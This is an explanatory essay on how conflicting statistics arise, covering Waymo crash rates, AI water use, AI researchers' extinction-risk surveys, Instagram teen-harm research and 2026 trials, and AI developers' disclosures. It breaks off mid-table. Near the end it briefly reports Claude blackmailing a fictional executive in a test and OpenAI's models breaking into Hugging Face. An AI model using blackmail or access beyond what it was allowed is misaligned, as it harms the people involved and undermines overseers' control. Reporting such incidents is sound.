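By the end of March 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles with nobody at the wheel. It reports 94% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 50. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) concluded that the cars are "much safer than human drivers".

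The size of Waymo's safety advantage depends heavily on which human drivers its cars are compared with. Waymo used police records of crashes in the places where it operates, excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 2.03 in Phoenix. Its own rate in San Francisco is 0.70, which is 90% below the local human rate but only 66% below the one in Phoenix. Comparing the cars with local drivers is fairer, and a critic who used a national average would mix city streets with quiet country roads.

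Waymo also had to allow for crashes that human drivers never report. It assumed that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and raised the human rate accordingly. Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes of any severity with this adjustment, and would have about 73% fewer without it. A sceptic can reasonably question the adjustment, but Waymo is still well ahead without it. The 94% figure for serious injuries does not depend on the adjustment.

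The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. They are the right group for estimating what would happen if Waymo replaced some of today's driving. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver in a new car needs a different comparison. Waymo acknowledges this would be useful, but says there is no suitable public data on taxi and ride-hailing drivers. Waymo also could not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

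Critics can make driverless cars look much worse by comparing every crash the cars' operators report with police records of human crashes. Operators must tell the US road-safety regulator about any contact that causes damage, while most human drivers do not call the police over a scratch. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, estimates that only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' self-driving vehicles were serious enough for a police report. Waymo estimates that 41% of its own reported collisions changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than one mile per hour.

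Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, had a different objection, according to *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*: Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2023, and Waymo's total was only a few thousandths of one percent of that. Waymo answers that the precision of its estimate depends on how many crashes its cars have had and how large the difference is, not on its share of all driving. Waymo is right about injuries, because its cars had about 157 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 860, a gap too large for chance to explain.

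The objection is much stronger for deaths. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, or one for every 80 million miles. At that rate, about three people would have died if humans had driven all of Waymo's miles, which is too few to show whether its cars kill fewer people. Combining deaths with serious injuries provides enough data, but it doesn't show whether deaths alone are lower.

Critics also note that Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, with no passengers to injure. Waymo replies that an empty car can still hurt people outside it. Its own data show 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected and 84% fewer that injured cyclists, and empty seats cannot account for either reduction.

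Tesla's comparison was much weaker. For the third quarter of 2025, the company reported roughly one crash for every 6.4 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance software, against a national average of one for every 0.7 million miles. But people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Tesla also counted only crashes that set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national figure includes less serious crashes. And a human driver is still responsible for taking over when the software has difficulty.

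The difference in roads alone could produce a large gap in crash rates. Suppose that drivers crash 0.5 times per million miles on highways and twice per million miles in cities, and that Autopilot changes neither rate. If 90% of Autopilot's miles are on highways, its overall rate is 0.65. If only 30% of ordinary driving is on highways, the ordinary rate is 1.55. Autopilot would appear 58% safer even though it prevented no crashes. Altman used a figure that supported the opposite conclusion but was also incomplete. He replied to Musk that more than 50 people had died in crashes related to Autopilot, without giving the number of miles driven or estimating how many people would have died without the software.

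### Units and denominators: how much water AI uses

Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* describes residents of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, who opposed a proposed Google data centre. The book originally said the data centre could need "more than one thousand times the amount of water consumed by the entire population" (WIRED, 2025). Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism group in Washington, questioned the figure, and Hao (2025) published a correction that showed her arithmetic.

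Hao had relied on a Chilean government document that gave the residents' water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres, which are 1,000 times larger. Google's plans allowed the centre to draw 169 litres per second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. The 88,000 residents used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019. The centre could therefore use 1.045 times as much as the residents, not 1,000 times as much. A quick check would have exposed the mistake, as Hao accepts. The wrong units imply that each resident used about 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass of water, when the correct figure is about 159 litres.

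Hao and her critic Masley still disagree after the correction. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, Masley calculated that the centre would use 22% as much water as the residents.

| Description of the same data centre | What lies behind it |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 times the residents' use | A document with the wrong units |
| 1.045 times the residents' use | The most that the centre could draw under Google's plans |
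| 0.22 times the residents' use | Masley's lower estimate of what it would draw |
| 3% of the municipal water system | Masley's lower estimate, as a share of a much larger supply |

Only the first of these is a plain error. Hao used the maximum because there is no scientific consensus on how far to discount it, and because companies sometimes ask for more water later. She now writes that the centre "could use" this much, which is accurate. Likely use is more helpful for estimating AI's total effect on water, but the maximum matters more to a town that must be able to supply it. Masley's wording was also flawed, because he wrote that the centre "is using" water when it was only a proposal.

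The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI wants our water* seems to contain the same unit error. It describes the data centre's 7.6 million litres a day as roughly what the community of Cerrillos uses in a year. By Hao's corrected figures, residents use about 14 million litres a day, so the data centre would use about half as much as they do.

Hao corrected a second passage, in which she had written that AI could "consume" 1.1 trillion to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year by 2027. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, had estimated that AI would use or withdraw that much. Withdrawal includes water that later returns to a river or sewage system, while consumption covers only water that is lost, mostly by evaporation. The estimate also included water used to generate AI's electricity. A company that reports only the water its own cooling systems evaporate will therefore give a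 far smaller number, though both figures may be accurate.

The figures for a single chatbot question differ even more. In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that ChatGPT used 519 millilitres of water, about a bottle, to write a 100-word email. Google later put the median text prompt to its Gemini app at 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, which is 2,000 times less. *The 500 mL Myth*, an anonymous web page, cites Altman's similar figure of 0.32 millilitres for an average ChatGPT query.

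Critics objected that Google had left out the water that power stations use to generate its electricity, as PC Gamer reported. The objection is fair but explains little of the gap. The International Energy Agency estimates that such indirect sources account for 60% of data centres' water consumption. If this holds for Google, its 0.26 millilitres covers the other 40%, and the full amount is 0.26/0.4 = 0.65 millilitres. The *Post*'s figure is still about 800 times larger.

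Most of the remaining difference comes from an old estimate for a different task, which Shaolei Ren of UC Riverside made for GPT-4 at an average American data centre. According to Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, Ren's earlier study of GPT-3 had found that a bottle of water covered 10 to 50 prompts. Masley thinks the GPT-4 figure was 50 to 250 times too high. Ren has since said that it depended on the assumptions of its time and does not describe today's systems. He now puts an average chatbot prompt at about 15 millilitres, including the water used by power stations. The gap between 15 and 0.65 millilitres is a real disagreement, or at least one that nobody can settle until companies publish more. Google estimated its water use per prompt from energy use rather than metering it, according to Inzonex's *AI water consumption*.

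Even a perfect figure for water use per prompt would not help the residents of Cerrillos, because a tiny amount multiplied by billions of prompts can still be too much for one local supply. Data centres also need the most water in hot weather, so one that averages a million litres a day but needs five million on the hottest day requires pipes and reservoirs for five million. Caltech argues that reporting laws may not help communities, since many bills do not ensure that the published figures show whether the local supply can meet a centre's demand. Ren's more recent research estimates that the necessary water infrastructure could cost $10 billion to $58 billion, as Danelski reports for UC Riverside.

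The AI researcher Andrew Ng has complained that the public's view of data centres is "far worse than the reality", and in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* he defends them as "incredibly efficient for the work they do". That may well be true of the water used per calculation. But opponents of a new centre usually worry about the total water used in their town, and a more efficient centre can still use more in total if it does much more work.

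### Average or tail: what AI researchers expect

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Of the respondents, 47% gave at least 10%.

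All three figures summarise the same 1,321 answers. To see how the same answers can produce different figures, suppose ten researchers give probabilities of 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 90%. The median is 5%, the mean is 16.4%, and four in ten give at least 10%. Removing the most pessimistic answer would lower the mean to 8.2% but leave the median at 5%.

A developer who wants to reassure people can say that the median researcher sees a 95% chance of avoiding such a disaster, while a critic can say that nearly half of researchers see at least a 10% chance of it. The first figure describes a typical opinion and the second describes how common serious worry is, but neither is the probability that the disaster will happen.

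*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes halting the race to build such systems, claims "broad consensus" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat. In support, it cites a survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. But 62% gave less than 10%, so on this threshold the worried researchers were a minority. A 5% threshold would have supported the claim better, because 58% of respondents reached it, which makes the worried researchers a majority.

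Even the wording of a threshold can matter. Grace and colleagues describe the same results in one place as the share of respondents who answered "greater than" 10% and in another as the share who answered at least 10%. Ten is a popular round number, so these shares could differ a lot. The correct description must be "at least 10%", because on one version of the question the median was 10% and the share was 51%. If 51% had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%.

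Present-harm critics can find support in the same survey. Asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of researchers chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. Grace and colleagues point out that people may call something concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) measured likelihood and impact separately in a survey of 120 AI experts and 400 US voters. Both groups thought existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging. Experts can therefore worry more about deepfakes and still think extinction would be worse.

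Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents the case of critics who connect the 2023 survey to effective altruism and think such polls distract people from present harms. Only 15% of those invited took part, and the figures would be too high if worried researchers were more likely to do so. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. It also reports that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of AI smarter than humans.

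This is a strong reply to the charge that activists produced the 5%. But it also shows that people who had hardly considered the question gave the same answer as everyone else, which is a reason to doubt how much knowledge the answer reflects. Without claiming that the forecasts are reliable, AI Impacts argues that they disprove the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried, and they are good enough for that purpose.

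The newest figures are similar. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. Estimates depend far more on who is surveyed than on a year's difference in timing. At a public event about existential risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate beforehand was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, as the paper on the event acknowledges.

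### What audiences do with conflicting figures

Experiments on other subjects suggest that people react to conflicting evidence in several ways, one of which is to become less sure. Van Antwerpen and colleagues found that readers of news stories believed a finding less if the scientist who disputed it was an expert in the field. Becoming less sure is sensible when experts really disagree, but a mistake when two figures only seem to conflict, because the reader discards information from both.

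People may also accept the evidence they like. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper gave 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents, two studies with opposite conclusions about whether it deters murder. Both groups found the study on their own side more convincing and said they had become surer of their original view. The finding that they became surer is less secure, because Miller and colleagues (1993) did not find the same general movement towards the extremes when they compared people's attitudes before and after reading such evidence, instead of asking them how much they had changed.

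People may also blame the experts when their estimates conflict. In *Conflict Aversion* (1999), Smithson found that people generally preferred two sources who agreed on a vague estimate to two who gave precise but contradictory ones, and found the contradictory sources less credible. Nagler (2014) found that Americans who had seen more contradictory news about nutrition were more confused about what to eat and more inclined to doubt nutrition advice in general. Her evidence came from a survey, so people who already distrusted the advice may have noticed more contradictions.

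Skill with numbers should help, but Kahan, Peters and colleagues reported a troubling exception in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They showed 1,111 Americans the results of an invented experiment and asked what it showed. For some participants, the experiment tested a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
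| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The cream appears to work from the counts alone, because 223 is the largest number in the table. The shares, which participants had to work out, show that patients did better without the cream. People with better numerical skills were more likely to get this right.

Other participants saw the same numbers labelled as the results of banning concealed handguns in some cities. Liberals now did better when the numbers showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better when they showed that crime increased. This political gap was larger among people who were good with numbers. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people accept a first impression that suits them, and do the harder calculation only when it doesn't.

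Later research has weakened the claim about numerate people. Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment using a plan registered in advance and found no convincing evidence that better numerical skills made people more biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample. People may still be less critical of figures they like, but there is now little reason to think that numerical skill makes this worse.

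None of these experiments used figures about AI. Opinions on AI have also followed party lines less closely than opinions on gun control, so the effects could be smaller. People who hear about 0.15% and 1.2 million can accept both figures, unlike the students who had to choose between the findings they read about the death penalty.

### How to reconcile two figures

In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which experts can reconsider their answers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that they gave 18 of the risks a greater than 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. This is compatible with the 2023 survey's median of 5% for extinction or something similar, although the difference could be mistaken for a sharp rise in alarm or a much more alarmist group of experts.

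| Question | Delphi study | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| What outcome did they measure? | A catastrophe, such as over 1 million deaths or over $100 billion in losses | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
| Over what period? | 2025 to 2030 | No time limit |
| Under what conditions? | Business as usual | None stated |
| Who answered? | 272 international AI experts | 1,321 researchers who had published in leading AI venues |
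| What does the figure summarise? | The number of risks rated above 10% | The median answer to one question |

The first row matters most, because a financial loss of $100 billion would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study even if nobody died. The same person could, without contradiction, put the chance of such a loss by 2030 at 30% and the chance of extinction at any time at 5%. Readers also can't add up the probabilities of the 18 risks to get an overall probability, because one event, such as a cyberattack by a hostile state, could fall under several of them.

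Some disagreements remain after these questions are answered. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Karger and colleagues, who asked several groups for the probability that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Both groups' figures used the same outcome, deadline and type of average, so the eightfold gap is a real disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

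## Social media: when the company under criticism holds the data

Readers can reconcile two figures by checking what each one measures, but only if both sides publish theirs. In the dispute over whether Instagram and similar platforms damage teenagers' mental health, the companies had detailed records of what users did and internal research into how users felt. Outside scientists relied mainly on surveys in which teenagers estimated their own screen time. Leaks and lawsuits have since made some of the internal research public, often in extracts chosen by the companies' critics.

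### The leaked slides

In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal research at Facebook, which owned Instagram and soon renamed itself Meta. One slide from 2019 was headlined "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Six months before the leak, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that research showed social apps could benefit mental health.

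The headline left out an important condition. As the company's head of research, Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, explained, the figure covered only girls who had said they were struggling with body image. If half of all girls struggle with it, one in three of those girls is one in six overall. The company's researchers had asked about twelve problems, and the girls who reported having them answered as follows on four:

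| Problem | Instagram makes it better | No effect | Instagram makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about 32.5% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |

Body image was the only one of the twelve issues on which more girls thought Instagram made things worse than thought it made them better. Raychoudhury added that even on body image, most girls said Instagram helped or had no effect, and 67.5% did say so. A critic could reply, just as accurately, that 78% said it did harm or had no effect.

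Some of the samples were very small. Fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered the questions about body image, according to the notes Facebook added to its *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*. Even in a random sample of 150, a result of 32.5% would be compatible with a true figure between 25% and 40%. Another slide, reporting that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, was based on focus groups with 40 young people, all of whom already had problems such as low self-esteem.

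The slides could not show whether Instagram had harmed anyone. Everyone surveyed used Instagram, so the researchers had no comparison group, and they asked teenagers only what they believed Instagram did to them. Facebook wrote in its annotations that the methods were "not appropriate for studying causality". This is correct, but it weakens the company's defence as much as the accusation. Raychoudhury acknowledged that the research had not measured cause and effect, yet she wrote that the slide "shows that Instagram helps many teens". A girl's belief that Instagram eases her loneliness is no better evidence of its effects than another girl's belief that it makes her dislike her body.

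Such beliefs are still some evidence of harm. If teenagers had a habit of blaming social media, they would probably have blamed it for all twelve problems. Instead they singled out body image, where one would expect an app full of flattering photographs to do damage. That was a good reason to run a proper experiment, and the company was in the best position to do so.

Raychoudhury also said that the slides highlighted the worst results on purpose, because staff used them to decide what to fix. If so, a journalist who quoted the most alarming slides was choosing from results that the researchers had already picked for being bad. Readers could not tell how much this mattered, because the company released the two main slide decks only after the leak.

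### Frances Haugen's testimony

Frances Haugen, a former product manager who had copied the documents, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October 2021. She said that Facebook's leaders knew how to make its products safer but put profit first, and that almost nobody outside the company could check what it said about itself.

Facebook replied that she had worked there for less than two years, had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives, and had repeatedly said she did not work on the subject in question. These facts were relevant to her account of what the leaders knew and wanted, but not to the slides, which anyone could now read.

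Zuckerberg asked why the company would have built a research programme if it wanted to ignore the results. He warned that people who attack organisations for studying their own effects are telling them it is "safer not to look at all". The problem is real, though he had an obvious interest in raising it. A company that never asks teenagers about body image has no findings to leak, so critics who treat every worrying internal result as a confession punish only the companies that do the research. But research that a company keeps to itself doesn't inform the public either.

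### The deactivation study

In a project code-named Mercury, Meta's scientists ran an experiment with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happened when people gave up Facebook for a week. These people reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to company documents quoted in a lawsuit by American school districts and reported in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The districts' lawyers say that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" had tainted the results. One employee insisted privately that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

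KSL's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, court filings allege* reported that Meta disputes the accusation and says the method was flawed. The objection has some force, because people know whether they have given up Facebook, and those who expect a break to do them good may report feeling better for that reason alone. But if Meta applied this objection only to unwelcome results, its published research would be as misleading as a tobacco company's. Outsiders could check this only if they knew whether Meta also dropped studies that had the same weakness but flattering results.

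Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) published a similar experiment, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, on about 35,000 American adults before the 2020 election. Some gave up Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, and the others for only one week. The longer break from Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to just ahead of 52% of it. The improvement for Instagram was 0.04 standard deviations and seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

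Meta's own staff helped to run that study, which counts against the idea that the company buries every unwelcome result. The published findings point in the same direction as Mercury's. Learning about Mercury should therefore hardly change the estimate of harm for a reader who already knew those findings, though it should make them less confident that Meta's published research is complete. Because Mercury tested a break from Facebook, it is only indirect evidence about teenagers on Instagram.

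The school districts' lawyers make a similar complaint about a survey. They say Meta's researchers found that 55% of Facebook users had "mild" problematic use and 3.1% had "severe" problems, but that the company published only an estimate that at most 3.1% of American users "experience problematic use" (both quoted in The Markup, 2026). One of the lawyers, Previn Warren, called this a lie. A researcher can reasonably reserve the word "problematic" for severe cases, as long as readers know that the definition leaves out milder ones. If the lawyers' account is right, a reader who thought at most 3.1% of users had any problems would have been badly wrong. But the lawyers chose these extracts to win a case, and the public has not seen everything they left out.

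### Opposite conclusions from the same surveys

Independent researchers had no such internal files, and they disagreed even though they had large public surveys. In 2018 the psychologist Jean Twenge and her colleagues used two American surveys to link screen time with depression and suicidal thoughts. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski reanalysed both surveys, along with a British one, in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), which covered 355,358 teenagers.

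Anyone who analyses a survey of teenagers' technology use and well-being has to decide which questions measure well-being, which technologies to count, and which other differences between teenagers to adjust for. Orben and Przybylski ran tens of thousands of combinations of these choices and looked at the whole range of results, a method called specification curve analysis. Teenagers who used more technology had slightly lower well-being, but the link was only a little more negative than the one between well-being and regularly eating potatoes. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being between teenagers.

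In *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020), a reply, Twenge, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues objected to the analyses included in the average. Many of them combined television with social media and boys with girls. If social media mainly harms girls, both choices make the measured effect smaller.

They also objected to some of the adjustments. If a girl's time on Instagram makes her quarrel with her parents, and the quarrels make her unhappy, an analyst who compares only girls who get on equally well with their parents will miss this part of the harm. But if unhappy homes drive girls both to Instagram and to depression, an analyst who does not adjust for these relationships will blame Instagram for harm caused by the home. Researchers cannot tell from the surveys alone which account is correct.

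Twenge, Haidt and colleagues later applied the same method specifically to girls' social media use. They found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 with poor mental health. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it explains, which here is about 1% to 4%, or up to ten times Orben and Przybylski's maximum.

Both calculations can be right, because they measure different things. A parent deciding whether a 12-year-old girl should have Instagram needs the figure for girls and social media, and an average that includes boys watching television is of little use. But researchers who look for the group with the strongest link tend to find one partly by luck, so they should check the result on new data.

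Some later work has narrowed the disagreement. In *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), Orben, Przybylski and colleagues found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15. Age and sex mattered, as Twenge and Haidt had argued. But lower life satisfaction also predicted heavier use a year later, so part of the link may come from unhappy teenagers using social media more.

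### Is 0.4% a small harm?

A factor can explain very little of the variation between people and still do serious harm. Suppose that one teenager in ten uses social media heavily, and that 16.5% of heavy users are depressed, against 10% of everyone else. Heavy use then explains only 0.4% of the variation in who is depressed, because most heavy users are not depressed and most depressed teenagers are not heavy users. Yet among a million teenagers, the higher rate among heavy users would mean 6,500 additional cases, which would be a serious harm if heavy use caused them.

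The same 0.4% can also be trivial. If well-being falls evenly as use rises, on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of 2, a teenager whose use is one standard deviation above average would score about 0.13 points lower than one with average use, too little for anyone to notice.

In a well-known medical trial of about 22,000 American doctors, 1.7% of those who took a placebo had a heart attack, compared with 0.9% of those who took aspirin. Aspirin cut the risk by almost half, but it explained only about 0.1% of the variation in who had a heart attack. The trial assigned treatments at random, so there was little doubt that aspirin made the difference. Nobody assigned screen time to the teenagers in the surveys, and if it causes none of their depression, the harm is zero however much of the variation it explains.

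The choice of format can therefore make the same data look harmless or frightening. Twenge and Campbell (2019), in *Media Use Is Linked to Lower Psychological Well-Being*, compared teenagers who spent at least five hours a day on digital media with those who spent less than one. The heavy users were 48% to 171% more likely to be unhappy, have low well-being or show risk factors for suicide. Twenge and Campbell also found that surveys that had seemed to support opposite conclusions gave similar results when analysed in the same way. A reader who sees only "0.4%" or only "171%" also needs the rate in each group and the number of people in it.

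### Who pays the researchers, and who gets the data

Scientists with no stake might settle the matter, but there are fewer of them than readers would guess. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. One of the team, Cailin O'Connor, had helped to build the model of tobacco propaganda. They looked for authors who had recently worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from them or collaborated with their staff. Of the 295 papers, 49% had such ties, but readers could have learned of a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties.

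Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had ties, but those who published most often in these journals almost always did. Among editors, 34% had ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. They had to assume that anonymous reviewers had ties as often as the 82 reviewers who let the journals print their names.

A tie to industry does not necessarily make a researcher biased. A researcher who once wrote a paper with a Google employee counts as having a tie, even if the new paper is about Facebook. Scientists may also work with companies because that is the only way to get the data. One pattern in the study would suit the industry, since ties were unusually common in research on why people share false news and unusually rare in research on how platforms shape what spreads. Papers on mental health had ties about as often as average,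 so the study gives no reason to think industry has been especially involved in that topic. It also did not test whether researchers with ties reach more reassuring conclusions.

Researchers who rely on a company for data are vulnerable to its mistakes. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a large dataset it had given to outside academics left out about half of its American users. Companies can also withdraw access. In 2023 X ended free access to its data for most researchers, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to follow public posts.

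Even a company that gives researchers generous access still controls some choices. Michael Wagner, whom the academics and Meta appointed to observe their joint research on the 2020 election, titled his 2023 report on the arrangement *Independence by permission*. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not think it a good model for the future, partly because outsiders could study only what Meta's staff told them was possible. The deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues came out of this project.

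### The trials of 2026

American courts can force a company to hand over documents. According to the privacy group EPIC, the states' case against Meta relied heavily on internal research obtained this way. The 2026 trials therefore seemed to give both sides a chance to argue in public from the same evidence.

| Month | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| March | A young woman against Meta and YouTube, Los Angeles | Jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million |
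| May | First school district chosen for trial | Settled with Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap |
| August | New Mexico against Meta | Court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm to young people |
| August | Four states against Meta, Oakland | Meta settled with nearly every state during the trial |
| November | Two teenagers against Snap, Los Angeles | Snap settled during the trial, after Meta, TikTok and YouTube had done so |

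Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) outlines these cases, and Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) covers the last of them. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, accused the companies of running away from the test cases. A judge refused to overturn the March verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies have appealed. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that case was about privacy and hate speech, so it is not evidence about teenagers' mental health.

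The March verdict is some evidence of harm, because the jury heard both sides and saw documents that most scientists had not. But jurors in a civil case only have to decide that a claim is more likely true than not, and these jurors were judging what had happened to one young woman, so their verdict can't show how many other teenagers the platforms have harmed.

Settlements are weaker evidence. In August Meta agreed to pay the states about $17 billion and to limit teenagers' use of its apps, while denying wrongdoing. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, report that Meta had told the court the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts thought unlikely or even impossible. They also put Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the settlement, paid over ten years, will cost the company less than 1% of that revenue a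 year. A company that expected to win might still accept such terms to avoid a small risk of a ruinous penalty.

The settlement also stopped evidence from coming out, because it ended the trial in its second week. The trial had been expected to run through October, and Zuckerberg had been expected to testify. An independent auditor will now have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. But Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix (*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026) that the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data. The settlement may still help in other ways. It bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026) and will set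 up a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online (Scientific American, *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*, 2026).

### What carries over to AI developers

The closest parallel in AI is the effect of chatbots on the people who use them. Only OpenAI could count how many ChatGPT users show signs of planning suicide, because only OpenAI has the conversations. Outsiders studying whether the chatbot helps or harms these users are in much the same position as those who studied Instagram. They can survey users, who may be wrong about what affects them, or wait for the company to run an experiment and publish it. The average effect could again be small even if a few people are seriously harmed.

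Outsiders can test how an AI model behaves more easily than they could test Instagram's effect on teenagers, which nobody could measure by opening an account. Anyone who doubts a developer's claim that its model refuses dangerous requests can send the model those requests and publish the answers. But outsiders can't do this with models that a company uses only internally, and those may be the most dangerous ones.

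AI developers have also published unflattering results voluntarily. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude had blackmailed a fictional executive in a test that outsiders would probably never have learned about otherwise. Other disclosures are weaker evidence of openness. OpenAI published its figures on suicidal users two months after the parents of a teenager who had died sued the company, and Hugging Face had already detected the break-in by OpenAI's models when OpenAI disclosed it. Even the blackmail result fits Anthropic's public warnings about powerful AI. A finding that a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier would be a harder test of a developer's candour, because publishing it could put customers off.

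OpenAI has passed a version of that test. In March 2025, it and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Because participants chose how much to use it, loneliness may have led to the heavy use, as with teenagers and Instagram. But readers got the method and the result together, whereas Facebook's annotations became public only through a leak.

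## Why people discount what companies say about their own products

Even when a company publishes its methods with its results, few people will read them, and most have to decide whether to take the company's word. Barnes and colleagues, drawing on work by Bromme and Goldman, suggest that people who can't evaluate a complicated scientific claim may have to decide whom to trust before they can decide what is true. Judging the source first saves a lot of effort, because testing whether an AI model would help somebody make a weapon takes specialist knowledge and weeks of work, while anyone can find out in a minute that the company vouching for the model also sells it.

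### Ability, benevolence and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as people's willingness to be vulnerable to a party they may be unable to monitor or control. It argues that trust depends on whether they think the other party has the skill to do what they are relying on it to do (ability), wishes them well apart from any profit to itself (benevolence), and keeps to principles they find acceptable, such as telling the truth (integrity).

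Honesty and expertise don't always go together. A start-up may sincerely believe that its chatbot is safe for children without knowing how to test it, while a large developer may know exactly what is wrong with its chatbot and keep quiet. A parent should doubt both companies' assurances, but looking into their motives would help only with the large developer.

People who distrust AI developers seem to doubt mainly their benevolence and integrity. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), the good things Americans most often associated with AI companies concerned the usefulness of their products. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 American adults, 61% of chatbot users said chatbots made them more productive. When YouGov had an AI system interview people about AI, 32% raised corporate responsibility, a topic that included worries about profit motives and transparency.

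Using a chatbot takes much less trust than believing its maker's safety claims, because someone who asks for a recipe loses little if the answer is bad. In the Pew survey, 49% of adults used chatbots, but 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. So a developer can't cite its number of users as evidence that the public believes what it says about safety.

### What the polls measure

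Pollsters have asked Americans about trust in different groups involved with AI, and in AI itself. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers businesses that use AI, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the leaders of AI companies, and YouGov (2026) asked about AI itself. The Washington Times (2026) reported an earlier Pew question about trust in the United States to regulate AI.

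| Pollster and date | What people were judging | Share with at least some trust |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026 | US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | 33% |
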